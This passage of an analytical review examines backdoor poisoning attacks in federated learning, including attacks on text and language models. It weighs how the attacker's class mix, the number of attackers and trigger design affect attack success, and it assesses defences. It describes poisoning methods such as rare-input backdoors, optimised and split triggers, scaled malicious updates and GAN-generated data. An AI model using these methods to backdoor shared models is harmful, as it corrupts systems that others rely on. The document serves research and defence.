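$$\frac{a}{a+h}$$

The attacker's share of such planes is 1 if only the attacker has them, 0.5 if it has half of them and 0.1 if it has a tenth. By this logic, the attack should succeed no more than half the time when the share is 0.5.

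One reason it can do better is that the attacker may train on its examples more often than honest clients train on theirs. In the 50% setting of the Reddit test, for example, the researchers distributed 40,000 copies of the correct sentence among the 80,000 clients, while the attacker had 100 copies of its own version. The server picked ten clients per round, and the attacker took part in every tenth round. Over ten rounds, the honest clients therefore trained on about 50 correct copies and the attacker on 100 false ones, so $a/(a+h)$ was about two thirds. In the 90% setting, it was still just over half.

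This advantage may also be why the paper's attacks needed so few malicious clients. According to *Attack of the Tails*, 0.5–1% of all clients were enough. When attackers took part less often, the model learned the backdoor more slowly, but still learned it with enough training. The settings are too different for a direct comparison with the failed attacks at 1% in *DarkFed*.

Using only rare data isn't always best, however. On CIFAR-10, the attack was weak when the attacker's data contained too few Southwest planes, and also when it contained only Southwest planes. The appendix describes a dataset of only rare inputs as slightly better for "Task 1", which is CIFAR-10, but it probably means the digit task, because that experiment's heading and figure caption refer to the digit and tweet tasks. If so, the best mix differs between tasks, and the appendix doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 result.

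An attacker also needs some idea of what data other clients have in order to know what they lack. The researchers chose their rare inputs by hand, and they suggest checking candidates with a statistical model fitted to ordinary examples. An attacker whose only ordinary examples are 3s and 8s could easily misjudge candidates this way, because a 5 might look rare even though most other clients have dozens of them.

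### Rare inputs and patch triggers

Honest clients also have no patched digits, so they don't directly contradict either kind of backdoor. The two kinds differ in the inputs on which they have to work.

In the Southwest plane attack, the attacker trains on 784 images made from 196 photographs, and the test uses images of other Southwest planes, so the backdoor only has to generalize from some of these planes to others. But in an all-to-one attack, the patch has to work on images of every source class, which otherwise look just like the honest clients' data. For example, honest clients keep training the model to classify 5s correctly, and the patch must override this. An attacker without any 5s can't train the model on patched 5s with the target label.

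The earlier bound on a backdoor's test error reflects the same distinction. For a patch that must work on all digits, the bound is useless if the attacker lacks even one of them. For the planes, the bound is as tight as it can be, because the test inputs and the attacker's relabeled examples are all of one kind. The rarity of the planes in the global data doesn't affect the bound.

The success rates of attacks on rare inputs and attacks that use a patch aren't comparable. A 90% success rate on images of Southwest planes affects a tiny share of all inputs, while a patch with the same rate works on almost any image someone adds it to.

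### Generating the missing classes

The attacker of Mei and colleagues wants a trigger that works on classes missing from its data, so it generates examples of those classes. A generative adversarial network (GAN) normally has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. This attacker has no real images of the missing classes to train a discriminator on, so it uses the global model in the discriminator's place. The generator learns to produce images that the global model confidently assigns to a class.

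The generator's objective also rewards an even spread of images across classes, so the method aims for equal class shares instead of estimating the global ones. Equal shares are a good guess for balanced benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In a task with one very common class and several rare ones, the generated images would still supply classes the attacker lacks, but they might move the attacker's class proportions away from the global ones.

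Mei and colleagues base their claimed gain of 20% to 60% for existing attacks on box plots, and the gain doesn't appear in any of their tables. The plots show ten runs at each level of heterogeneity, with a different target class in each run. Mei and colleagues don't say whether the gain is in percentage points or relative. If the ASR without generated images was 30%, a gain of 60 percentage points would raise it to 90%, while a relative gain of 60% would raise it to 48%. Percentage points seem more likely, because they report in their conclusion a gain of more than 60% for attacks that missing data had made "ineffective", and a relative gain of that size would leave such attacks largely ineffective.

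The paper's table of success rates covers only its modified attack, in which the trigger should affect certain source classes but not others.

| Dataset | 1 source class | 3 source classes | 5 source classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 76% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 75% | 65% |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 71% | 68% | 59% |

These rates count only images from the chosen source classes. The table has no column for an attacker without generated images, so it can't confirm the gain. Mei and colleagues suspect that the rates fall from left to right because it is hard for the model to separate affected from unaffected classes when there are several of each. If so, a backdoor for all classes would not necessarily be even harder.

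Some of the settings favor the attacker. At least one of its ten clients takes part in every round, whereas with random selection about a third of the rounds would have none. Malicious clients also triple their updates by default. On MNIST, this tripling alone raised the ASR of the modified attack by as much as 50%, though it is again not stated whether these are percentage points. Scaling the update may therefore matter as much as generating the missing data. Scaling helped the attackers in Zawad and colleagues' experiments much less, but they made up half of the clients and so had less to gain.

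The default heterogeneity index of 0.6 is also slightly unclear, because with ten classes it falls between five classes per client (0.56) and four (0.67). More importantly, the paper shows examples of the generated images but doesn't measure how closely the attacker's data resemble the global data once those images are added. The images may also have helped simply by making the attacker's data more varied.

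*PoisonGAN* (2021) is an earlier attack for clients without suitable training data. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020), a survey, describes the general approach: the attacker uses a GAN to reconstruct other participants' data, labels the results as it chooses and trains on them. The attacker doesn't need access to other participants' devices because the global model it receives can guide the generator. According to Mei and colleagues, *PoisonGAN* can recover only one class, and only when all members of that class look similar. It might therefore produce usable images of the digit seven but would struggle with CIFAR-10's birds. Mei and colleagues also note that it sometimes multiplied the malicious update by as much as 40. *PCDM* (2026) adds that GAN images can be so consistent that they reveal the poisoning, and proposes using a diffusion model, another type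 of image generator, instead.

### Can a client work out the global class shares?

Security tests of federated learning tend to assume that attackers know the data distribution, as Hao, Hussain and colleagues point out in *GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks*. In practice, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, clients can't even tell whether the data are IID, because they can't see each other's data. This weakens the idea that the global distribution is a "public secret" when data are IID, since an attacker couldn't tell from its own data alone whether its mix was a good guide to the global one.

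Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning*, tested whether a client can infer each class's share of the training data from the global model. Their attacker has examples of every class it wants to measure and knows roughly how many clients take part in each round, and how many classes and examples a typical client has. It trains copies of the global model on one class at a time and records how the weights leading to each output change. It then compares these changes with the global model's actual change over a round to estimate how many clients held each class. With ten clients per round, the estimate was off by at most one client in 91–100% of rounds, depending on the class and dataset. Success rates fell to as low as 82% when clients trained in very small batches or made more passes over their data between rounds. Another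 method needs only one global model and sorts the classes into groups by size. Late in training, it sorted every class correctly in 95–100% of runs.

The attacker's estimates of how many clients held a class are less impressive when compared with a simple guess. In the ten-class tests, each client had three, four or five main classes, so on average four of the ten clients in a round held a given class. If clients were equally likely to have three, four or five, an attacker that always answered "four" would be within one of the correct number about two thirds of the time. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could tell if a class appeared in a round, and it succeeded 92–99% of the time. In their set-up, a given class would be absent from fewer than 1% of rounds, so an attacker that always answered "yes" would do at least as well.

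Sorting classes by size is harder to get right by chance, and probably more useful to a backdoor attacker. In the test, each class in the largest group had four times as many examples as a class in the middle group and five times as many as one in the smallest. In a preliminary experiment, however, the difference between two classes became obvious only when one was about four times as large as the other. The paper doesn't explain how the method separated the middle group from the smallest, even though classes in the middle group were only a quarter larger.

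Groups aren't the same as class shares, but even a rough order of sizes could help the attacker. Suppose the three groups contain four, three and three classes. If the attacker uses equal amounts of all ten classes, its data has a chi-squared distance of 0.66 from the global mix. If it knows which four classes are the large ones and guesses that they are twice as big as the others, the distance falls to 0.17, even though the guess is wrong by a factor of two or more.

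A client can therefore sometimes get a useful estimate of the global class shares, but only if it already has examples of every class. An attacker with only 3s and 8s can't use the method to find out how common 5s are. It could generate examples first, and Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest using a GAN when an attacker has too few. However, errors in the generated images might affect the estimate. A server that tries to hide the class shares would have to account for this kind of inference.

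How often the attacker sees the global model also matters, because the estimates for a single round compare two successive models. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, two successive rounds both include at least one malicious client only about 45% of the time. The sorting method avoids this problem because it needs only one model.

*Whispers of Data* (2025), which has a somewhat different aim, simulates virtual clients to infer the class shares of one target client. This kind of attack goes back to a method that analyses a participant's uploaded gradients, which an ordinary malicious client can't see.

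### Which data the attacker has to match

Most of these results make sense if the attacker's triggered examples need to resemble the inputs on which the backdoor must work. In an all-to-one attack with an added trigger, those inputs come from the global distribution, excluding the target class, so the global mix is a natural reference for the attacker's data and missing classes hurt the attack. An attacker who wants a backdoor that responds to Southwest planes needs pictures of Southwest planes, and benefits if other clients have none.

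*DarkFed* doesn't fit this rule, since its traffic signs resemble neither cats nor trucks. But it separates the trigger from the image content in another way, by training the model to keep its outputs for the unmodified signs and change them only when the trigger is present. The rest of the image matters less as the model learns to respond more reliably to the trigger alone.

A rival explanation is that a poor class mix may do less damage when the model has already learned the ordinary classes. *Attack of the Tails* and *DarkFed* both begin their federated attacks with a model that already performs well, classifying 78% and 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, respectively. Their attackers only have to add a backdoor. In the experiments of Zawad and colleagues, half of the clients were malicious throughout training, so the attackers' data also taught the model much of its ordinary task. Testing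 the same class mixes early and late in training, with a small share of malicious clients, would help to separate this explanation from the others.

The table shows when matching the global class mix seems to matter. No single study varies all the conditions in the table, so its rows are based on comparisons between different attacks and datasets.

| Trigger | Training target for unmodified examples | Classes the attacker lacks | Does a match matter? | Main evidence |
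|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added trigger for all source classes | true labels | few or none | probably, but the size of the effect is uncertain | Zawad and colleagues |
| Added trigger for all source classes | true labels | several | yes, and generated examples of the missing classes seem to help | Mei and colleagues |
| Added trigger for all source classes | the clean model's own outputs | all | little, if the substitute images are varied enough | Li, Wan and colleagues |
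| Added trigger for chosen source classes | true labels | some of the source classes | examples of the source classes probably matter more than the overall mix | Mei and colleagues |
| Rare natural input | true labels | any, as long as it has the rare input | no, and the attack is stronger if other clients lack the input | *Attack of the Tails* |

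## Benchmarks, audits and evidence from deployed systems

Most of the evidence that the attacker's class mix matters comes from a few experiments with unusual settings, such as making half of all clients malicious. More recent studies use more standard settings, and one has hundreds of paired runs. None of them varies the attacker's class mix by itself, but some of their results limit how much it can matter.

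### Changing every client's data at once

Most tests of heterogeneity repartition the whole dataset, which changes the attacker's data and the honest clients' data together. These two changes seem to have opposite effects, so a steady attack success rate could mean that neither matters or that they cancel out.

*SPA* tests five Dirichlet values on three image datasets. One of 100 clients is malicious and has only its own share of the dataset. The paper doesn't report which classes that share contains. The attack trains the model to represent triggered images internally in the same way as target-class images. It therefore needs some target-class images, which is why the paper names their scarcity as the main difficulty with heterogeneous data. The attack success rate was between 99.24% and 100% in all fifteen tests.

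*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also gives the attacker one client in 100 and only that client's data, and again does not report the class mix. The server picks this client in about five of the attack's 50 rounds. The paper compares a mild split with an extreme one, both for its own attack and for an older one called A3FL. Both attacks optimise the trigger by adjusting its pixels until the current model tends to choose the target class.

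The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging. The second and third columns are original calculations, which assume that the Dirichlet parameter applies to each of the ten classes separately. The third column gives the share of clients with less than 1% of their data in a given class.

| Dirichlet parameter | Expected chi-squared distance | Clients almost without a given class | ASR, SPA | ASR, DOPA | ASR, A3FL |
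|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 62% | – | 99.99% | 17.02% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 23% | 99.65% | – | – |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | – | 100% | 99.20% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 9% | 99.91% | – | – |
| 5 | 0.18 | almost none | 99.42% | – | – |
| 10 | 0.09 | almost none | 99.96% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | almost none | 100% | – | – |

The distances for DOPA and A3FL could be larger. Qin and colleagues credit their split to *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, whose parameter is the total over all classes. Under that definition, the distances would be 8.2 at a parameter of 0.1 and 4.7 at 0.9, which doesn't fit well with their description of 0.9 as mild.

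The steady results for SPA don't show that the attacker's mix is unimportant, because an attack that already works on 99.65% of images has almost no room to improve. The paper also reports an ordinary attack, in which one client trains on a mixture of triggered and clean images, that worked on only 67% of CIFAR-10 images at a parameter of 1. Varying the parameter for this attack would have been a more sensitive test, but the paper varies it only for SPA.

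The paper also does little to test the scarcity of target-class images. At 0.5, almost a quarter of clients would have fewer than five target-class images among 500, but such clients are rare at the higher values, and the paper doesn't report how many its attacker had. This scarcity is a problem specific to this kind of attack, because an attacker who puts a patch on other digits and relabels them as 7 doesn't need any sevens.

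A3FL's fall from 99% to 17% looks much more like the decline that Zawad and colleagues found. The attacker's data are a plausible cause. In A3FL, the attacker designs the trigger on one malicious client's images, and at a parameter of 0.1 most of these images probably come from one or two classes. But DOPA uses the same kind of client and still reached 99.99%. In DOPA, the attacker designs the trigger on several copies of the global model, each trained on a different part of the attacker's data. These copies imitate the differences between clients' training, but they can't supply missing classes. If missing classes caused A3FL's fall, they should have hurt DOPA too, unless DOPA's trigger works for another reason.

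Chance is also a possible explanation, because Qin and colleagues ran all their attacks with a single random seed. Each figure therefore depends on one random draw of the attacker's classes and one of the rounds it joins. A client with a 10% chance of selection in each of 50 rounds joins two or fewer about 11% of the time and eight or more about 12% of the time.

### Triggers that work without a backdoor

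Qin and colleagues tested their optimised trigger on a model that had never received a malicious update, and the model still classified 50.38% of triggered CIFAR-10 images as the target class. In some other runs, a defence rejected every malicious update, yet the attack success rate (ASR) was 40–50%. Dao and colleagues found that IBA, another attack that optimises its trigger, had an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning began.

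These triggers are partly adversarial examples. They exploit features that an unpoisoned model already associates with the target class, so a high ASR doesn't mean the model has learned a backdoor. If the ASR is 50% on an unpoisoned model and 100% on the attacked model, poisoning has added 50 points. The attacker's class mix could affect both the baseline ASR and the increase, because the attacker uses its data to design the trigger and then to train the model on that trigger.

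An ordinary corner patch is better for studying the class mix, since it has little effect on an honest model. Zawad and colleagues' result concerns how well a model learns a trigger, and the near-perfect scores of DOPA and IBA don't contradict it. The transfer to honest models also depends on the task. When Qin and colleagues repeated their test against the same defence with Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ASR was consistently low.

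### Results under standard settings

Dao and colleagues ran several attacks with the same clients, attacker share (10%) and random selection. Each attack starts once the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. Malicious clients poison 20 of the 64 images in each batch. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds, with plain averaging and no defence.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
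| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Patch split among malicious clients | 37.8% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| Optimised trigger from a generator (IBA) | 100% | 97.6% |

The benchmark uses one Dirichlet value, 0.5, for CIFAR-10 and splits FEMNIST by writer. Dao and colleagues don't report the malicious clients' class mixes. The two columns also differ in their images, number of classes, model and number of clients, so we can't use them to determine whether label skew affects an attack more than differences in handwriting.

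When the attacker's share is fixed, an attack's success depends heavily on its design. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack's success rate is 62 percentage points higher than the weakest's. The success rate of a fixed patch has plenty of room to rise or fall, so this attack would be a good choice for repeating the experiment with 25 class mixes.

The result for rare inputs adds to the evidence from *Attack of the Tails*. Dao and colleagues describe such backdoors as generally more persistent than those with a fixed patch, because ordinary training disrupts them less. They measure persistence by counting the rounds after the attack in which the ASR stays above 50%. On FEMNIST, the rare-input backdoor lasted 198 rounds and the fixed-patch backdoor lasted 48, but on CIFAR-10 they lasted 0 and 263 rounds respectively. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of how quickly the rare-input backdoor faded,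 because its average ASR was below 50% even before the attack stopped. The support for their general claim therefore comes mostly from FEMNIST.

Dao and colleagues also compared malicious clients that share one dataset with those that each have their own. The results of two methods designed to make backdoors last longer depended on whether the clients shared data. They attribute this to clients with different data sending updates that point in different directions and so reinforce each other less.

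This is the closest the benchmark comes to varying the attacker's data, but a shared dataset makes the malicious updates more alike and may also be closer to the global class mix, as pooled data usually are. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving all malicious clients the same badly skewed dataset, so that their updates would be similar but their class mix would be far from the global one.

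### Clients that resemble the attacker

Attack success rate (ASR) is usually measured on one global model. In personalised federated learning, each client adapts the global model to its own data, so a backdoor may work on one client's model and fail on another's. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* therefore measures ASR for each client. With 0.5% of clients compromised, its attack had an ASR above 70% on 15% of honest clients, even when the server used defences. If the ASR on the remaining clients were 5%, the average would be about 15%, which might look like a failed attack.

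The attacker in this paper pools the data of all the clients it controls and trains a backdoored model $X$ on the pool. These clients then send updates that pull the global model towards $X$. The threat model does not specify the pool's class distribution.

A simple calculation illustrates the paper's claim that scattered honest updates help such an attack. Suppose a round has one malicious and nine honest updates, all of length 1. If the honest updates point in the same direction, their sum has length 9. If they are at right angles to each other, it has length 3. Scattering therefore reduces the combined force against the malicious update to a third, provided that the honest updates would have opposed the backdoor when aligned.

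The simplified loss function in the paper doesn't produce this advantage by itself. It adds up the squared distances from the global model to $X$, once for each malicious client, and to each honest client's best model $\theta_i^*$. If a share $c$ of clients is malicious and $\bar\theta$ is the average of the honest clients' best models, the minimum is at

$$\theta^* = cX + (1-c)\,\bar\theta$$

This formula depends only on the average $\bar\theta$, so the scatter around it has no effect. Heterogeneity can help the attacker in the short run, or because real loss functions aren't quadratic, but it doesn't change this long-run balance.

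The paper's first experiment tested two older attacks on a sentiment dataset with 5,600 clients and Dirichlet parameters from 0.01 to 100. Raising the share of malicious clients from 0.1% to 1% made only a modest difference at any level of heterogeneity, so this experiment doesn't show that heterogeneity helps attackers in general either. The claimed benefit is best understood as specific to attacks that coordinate their updates. It relates to heterogeneity in the honest clients' data, so an attacker whose own data are skewed could still be at a disadvantage.

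The paper also found a higher risk for clients whose data resemble those of the compromised clients. For personalised models, the useful reference may therefore be the victim's distribution rather than the global one. An attacker with only 3s and 8s has data far from a balanced global mix but very close to those of a client that also has only 3s and 8s. It might do well against that client and badly against most others, and an average over clients would hide the difference.

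*Bad-PFL* (2025) reports that existing attacks fail on personalised models because hand-made triggers don't survive the adaptation to each client's data. Its own attack uses features of natural data as the trigger, which any model trained on such data will learn anyway. The abstract mentions experiments on three benchmark datasets but doesn't specify the attacker's data or class mix. The result fits the earlier evidence on rare inputs, where ordinary training also does less to remove a backdoor that it doesn't contradict. However, as with DOPA's trigger, the ASR may not depend much on poisoning, because honest models already use these features.

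### More attackers or a split trigger?

Zawad and colleagues concluded from their heat maps that the class mix often matters more than the number of attackers. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) audited distributed backdoors, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and found that the number of attackers has a large effect. Earlier papers had compared several clients that each used one piece with a single client that used the complete trigger. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of splitting the trigger from the benefit of having more attackers. None of the nineteen attack studies in the audit compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same clients.

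Lian and colleagues made this comparison in 875 paired runs, a total that seems to include 20 runs that didn't finish. They simulated 100 clients, with ten selected per round and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. They kept the clients' data and the order of selection the same within each pair.

| Change | Average effect on ASR |
|---|---|
| Four or 14 attackers instead of one, all using the complete trigger | +7.5 to +83.4 points |
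| One piece of the trigger per client instead of the complete trigger, same attackers | −16.5 to +18.5 points |

Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) with every random seed in all 30 combinations of dataset, model and test conditions. The effect of splitting the trigger depended mainly on where the pieces were in the image. The second range covers only comparisons in which training could be tuned equally for both versions. In the original settings, which Lian and colleagues had chosen for the complete trigger, splitting lowered the ASR by more than 50 percentage points on some small networks.

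Several differences in design could explain why attacker numbers matter so much here and so little in the heat maps:

- *Budget.* When Zawad and colleagues added malicious clients, they divided a fixed number of poisoned examples among them. In the audit, four attackers had about four times as many poisoned examples and sent about four times as many malicious updates as one.
- *Starting point.* With one attacker among 100 clients, only 10% of rounds include a malicious client. With four, 35% do, and with 14, 80% do. In the default setting of Zawad and colleagues, half of the clients in every round were malicious, so additional ones probably made less difference.
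- *What stays constant.* The audit never varies the class mix deliberately, so it can't show whether the mix matters more or less than attacker numbers.

Other results also suggest that the number of malicious clients matters most when it is small. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, the older attack Neurotoxin had an ASR of 0.76% with one malicious client and 63.5% with ten. In *DarkFed*, two attacks likewise failed when only 1% of clients were malicious.

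However, the audit's comparison of one attacker with four doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of attackers, because adding three clients' data also improves the attacker's combined mix. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the mix's expected distance falls from 1.5 to about 0.38.

One of the audit's additional tests helps to separate the effect of more malicious updates from the effect of more clients' data. On CIFAR-10, attackers sent scaled-up malicious updates in four early rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. Four attackers that each sent one update kept an ASR 22.8 points higher than a single attacker that sent one. But a single attacker that sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four attackers, even though it had only one client's data. The number of malicious updates therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the other three clients' data could have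 added little.

The audit's test is fairly strong evidence that the class mix does not have a large effect in every setting. In the appendix of Zawad and colleagues, a distance of 0.5 lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 33%. In the audit's test, replacing four clients' data with one client's data lowered the ASR by at most a few points, although the expected distance was about four times as large.

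The test favours the single attacker in two ways. First, the malicious updates were scaled up to keep their full weight after averaging, and the ASR was 90–98% immediately after the last one, which may have hidden a weaker trigger. Second, the four attackers took turns, so each update was trained on one client's skewed data and none benefited directly from the combined mix. Repeating the test without scaling, and with each of the four attackers training on the pooled data, would be more informative.

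The audit also gives some evidence on the effect of the attack budget when the number of attackers is fixed. In one arrangement on CIFAR-10, clients that each had one piece of the trigger beat clients with the complete trigger by 16.6 points after 100 honest rounds. They beat clients that put the complete trigger on a quarter as many images by 29.0 points. If both figures refer to the same round, poisoning a quarter as many images lowered the attackers' score by about 12 points. The budget therefore matters when 4% of clients are malicious, an effect that didn't appear in the heat maps at much higher shares.

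Zawad and colleagues also split the trigger among malicious clients in the original experiments. In the audit, Lian and colleagues found that models trained this way learn several partly independent triggers. A single piece typically achieved 86% of the complete trigger's ASR, compared with 19% for models trained on the complete trigger. If malicious clients hold different classes, each piece may appear on only some kinds of digit. The malicious clients' combined data could then look balanced even though, for example, no training image of a 5 carries the upper left piece. Zawad and colleagues' results might therefore have been different if every malicious client had used the complete trigger.

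### Attacker shares in production

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that poisoning experiments often assume more malicious clients than an attacker could realistically control in production. They concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences. Their analysis focused on untargeted attacks, which try to lower a model's overall accuracy, so it doesn't establish how robust production systems are to backdoors.

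More recent backdoor studies still vary widely in the share of clients they assume the attacker controls. *A Client-level Assessment* cites 0.01–10% as the range considered practical in the literature. Dao and colleagues use the top of that range, while *SPA* and Qin and colleagues use a single client out of 100, or 1%. In a system with a million phones, 1% would be 10,000 phones.

The share of malicious clients determines how often the attacker can act. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 10% of all clients are malicious, it picks five malicious clients per round on average. At 0.1%, it picks one about every 20 rounds, and at 0.01%, about every 200. An attack like the one in *DOPA*, with about five opportunities in 50 rounds, would take much longer at these lower shares.

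The absolute number of malicious clients also matters because it determines how much data the attacker can pool. In a system with a million phones, 0.01% is 100 phones. If their owners are a random sample of all users, and each phone's class proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5 over ten balanced classes, the pooled data's expected distance from the global distribution is 0.015. A single client with 600 IID examples gets equally close. An attacker with these 100 phones can estimate the global distribution very well but has very little influence on each round.

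In a group of ten hospitals, the attacker has the opposite problem. One malicious hospital takes part in every round with a weight of about 10%, but it has only its own patients' data. Its expected distance from the global mix is about 1.5, or somewhat lower if that mix includes the hospital's own data. Simulations with 100 clients and ten attackers fall between these cases. Their attackers have more influence than most attackers on phones would have, and a better mix of data than most single hospitals.

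The class mix is therefore likely to matter more among a few organisations than among millions of phones. The main exception is when the attacker's phones have similar owners, because pooling then helps much less.

Benchmarks cover the hospital case poorly. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests include no medical data and that a Dirichlet split may not reflect organisations whose data differ greatly. They also note that clients in real systems join and leave unpredictably, whereas their simulated population stays fixed.

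### Text and language models

Dao and colleagues include two text tasks, both split by user. A small recurrent network predicts the next word in Reddit posts, and the language model ALBERT classifies the sentiment of tweets. The trigger is a fixed phrase. Malicious clients make up 10% of all users, poison all of their own text and scale up their updates. The ASR stayed above 95% during the attack and for another 200 rounds of honest training.

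The paper doesn't report or vary the attackers' mix of text, and the attack success rate is so high that any effect of the mix would be hard to detect. The attacks succeeded even though the attackers trained on no clean examples, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need them when its updates are large enough.

The tweet dataset has about 1.6 million tweets from 660,000 users, an average of 2.4 per user. Even if each user's tweets were a random sample of all tweets, a typical user's mix of positive and negative tweets would be a poor guide to the global mix. The formula for IID data gives an expected distance of at least 0.42 between the two. Heterogeneity in naturally split data is thus partly a result of small samples, and pooling data across clients reduces that part quickly. With control of 10% of users, or about 66,000, an attacker could easily estimate the share of positive tweets.

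Class mix has a different meaning in next-word prediction, where each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary is a class. An average author has fewer than 250 posts in the dataset, so most words never appear in one author's data, and chi-squared distance would mainly reflect which rare words an author happens to use. Whether a backdoor works probably depends more on whether the attacker has placed the trigger phrase in sufficiently varied contexts. Missing data is also easier to supply for text, because an attacker can write or generate sentences on topics its users never mention, whereas a hospital can't easily produce realistic scans of a disease it never treats.

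These are small models by current standards. No published experiment on federated fine-tuning of large language models seems to vary the attacker's data while keeping honest clients' data fixed. The nearest evidence comes from Clarke and colleagues, who found that matching clean examples helped language models learn a trigger, but in centralised training. Lian and colleagues list text triggers in federated instruction tuning, where clients jointly train a language model to follow instructions, as an open problem for split triggers.

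A useful experiment could give all attackers the same trigger phrase and number of poisoned examples but different kinds of text. Honest clients might have questions about medicine, law and cooking, while one attacker has only cooking questions. The attack success rate on medical and legal questions would show whether the trigger transfers to other topics. Adding a second attacker who has all three topics, but in different proportions from the honest clients, would help separate the effect of missing topics from the effect of an unusual mix.

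### No measurement from a deployed system

No one appears to have measured a real attacker's data distribution in a deployed federated system. Researchers simulated all the attacks described here. Zawad and colleagues, for example, tested 25 class mixes. Their results show what could happen with those mixes, but not how often real attackers would have them.

Such a measurement would be hard to obtain. The server never receives clients' data, and a malicious client has no reason to describe its data honestly. With *secure aggregation*, a technique that gives the server only the combined update, the operator can't inspect one client's contribution. Without secure aggregation, the operator could try to estimate a suspicious client's class shares from its update, but the attacker's relabelled examples would distort the estimate.

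Operators could more easily measure how much honest clients' data differs, for example by asking volunteers to report their class counts. Researchers could then draw simulated attackers from this population instead of from a Dirichlet distribution. This would give realistic class mixes for attackers who compromise ordinary clients at random, but not for those who choose their victims or collect extra data.

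## Defence experiments

If an attack works better when the attacker's class mix is close to the global one, the server might weaken it by hiding the global mix. Zawad and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which the server announces false class shares and the attackers build their data to match them. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) by the chi-squared distance between the false and true shares.

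| Dataset | Distance 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 91% | 45% | 33% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| Sent140 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The paper's main text reports a smaller drop in ASR, from 80% to an average of 46% at a distance of about 0.8. These figures can't come from this table, where the average over the three datasets is 92% at a distance of zero, 22% at 0.7 and 17% at 0.9. The text probably describes other runs, so it is unclear whether false shares cut the ASR by a little less than half or by about four fifths.

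On Sent140, the backdoor may have disappeared completely. The task has only two classes, so a model without a backdoor would also score 10–20% if it misclassified that share of the tweets.

The test assumes that attackers believe the class shares the server announces and have enough data to build any mix. An attacker could ignore the announcement and use equal amounts of every class, which matches CIFAR-10 exactly. It could also pool the records of ten malicious clients. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, the pooled data has an expected distance of 0.15, which is smaller than that of any false mix in the table. False shares work mainly against an attacker that has plenty of data but relies on what the server publishes.

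Falsified shares also mislead everyone other than the attacker. A hospital, for example, needs to know how common each disease was in the training data to judge whether a model suits its patients. Withholding the shares would do less harm than falsifying them, but Zawad and colleagues don't test it separately. They also suggest, but don't test, having the server add its own data to change the global mix.

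### Retraining each update on the server

Zawad and colleagues' second defence targets attackers that poison only the last batch of their local training. The server treats every client as malicious. Before averaging, it trains each returned model on an IID dataset held by the server, which is a tenth the size of the full dataset.

| Dataset | ASR without retraining | ASR with retraining |
|---|---|---|
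| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 26% |
| FEMNIST | 96% | 21% |
| Sent140 | 100% | 36% |

The reductions are large, but the server used a large dataset. It held a tenth of CIFAR-10's training data, or 5,000 images, which is 20 times as many as one client has. With 20 clients per round, a server that makes a single pass over this set for every returned model processes 100,000 images, while the clients together process 5,000. The paper doesn't report how many passes the server made or how the defence affected the model's ordinary accuracy.

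The server also needs a random sample of the global distribution, which the attacker lacked. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, similarly recommends a defence based on server-held data against label flipping, an attack that changes labels without adding a trigger, when clients are heterogeneous only if the server's data resemble the data the model will be used on. A server that can collect such a sample may have less need for federated learning.

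Secure aggregation can rule out the method, as Zawad and colleagues acknowledge. The server could still train the averaged model on its own data. *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 256 clean images, and the ASR fell only from 67% to 60%. However, 256 images are far fewer than 5,000, so the comparison doesn't show that retraining must happen before averaging.

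### Spacing out the clients

Another defence limits how often the server can pick the same client, without altering the updates. Zawad and colleagues argue that longer gaps between selections give the model time to forget the backdoor.

| Dataset | Gap of at least 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 87% | 16% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 23% | 11% |
| Sent140 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

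These gaps don't fit the paper's training set-up. With 200 CIFAR-10 clients and 20 per round, the server runs out of eligible clients after ten rounds. With 179 FEMNIST clients and 17 per round, the limit is almost the same. On Sent140, the server would run out after five rounds, and the whole training lasts only ten. In such a short training run, all three gaps would let each client take part at most once, yet the ASR is 100% with the shortest gap and 20% with the others.

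The server must have picked fewer clients per round in these tests, or training must have differed in some other way. With a gap of 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, the server could pick at most four clients per round. Picking fewer clients might itself affect the ASR, so we can't conclude from the table that spacing caused the drop.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful when half of all clients are malicious, the default in these experiments, because while one malicious client waits, others take its place. Spacing seems more promising against an attacker with one or two clients, but the paper doesn't report that case.

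### Why honest clients look suspicious

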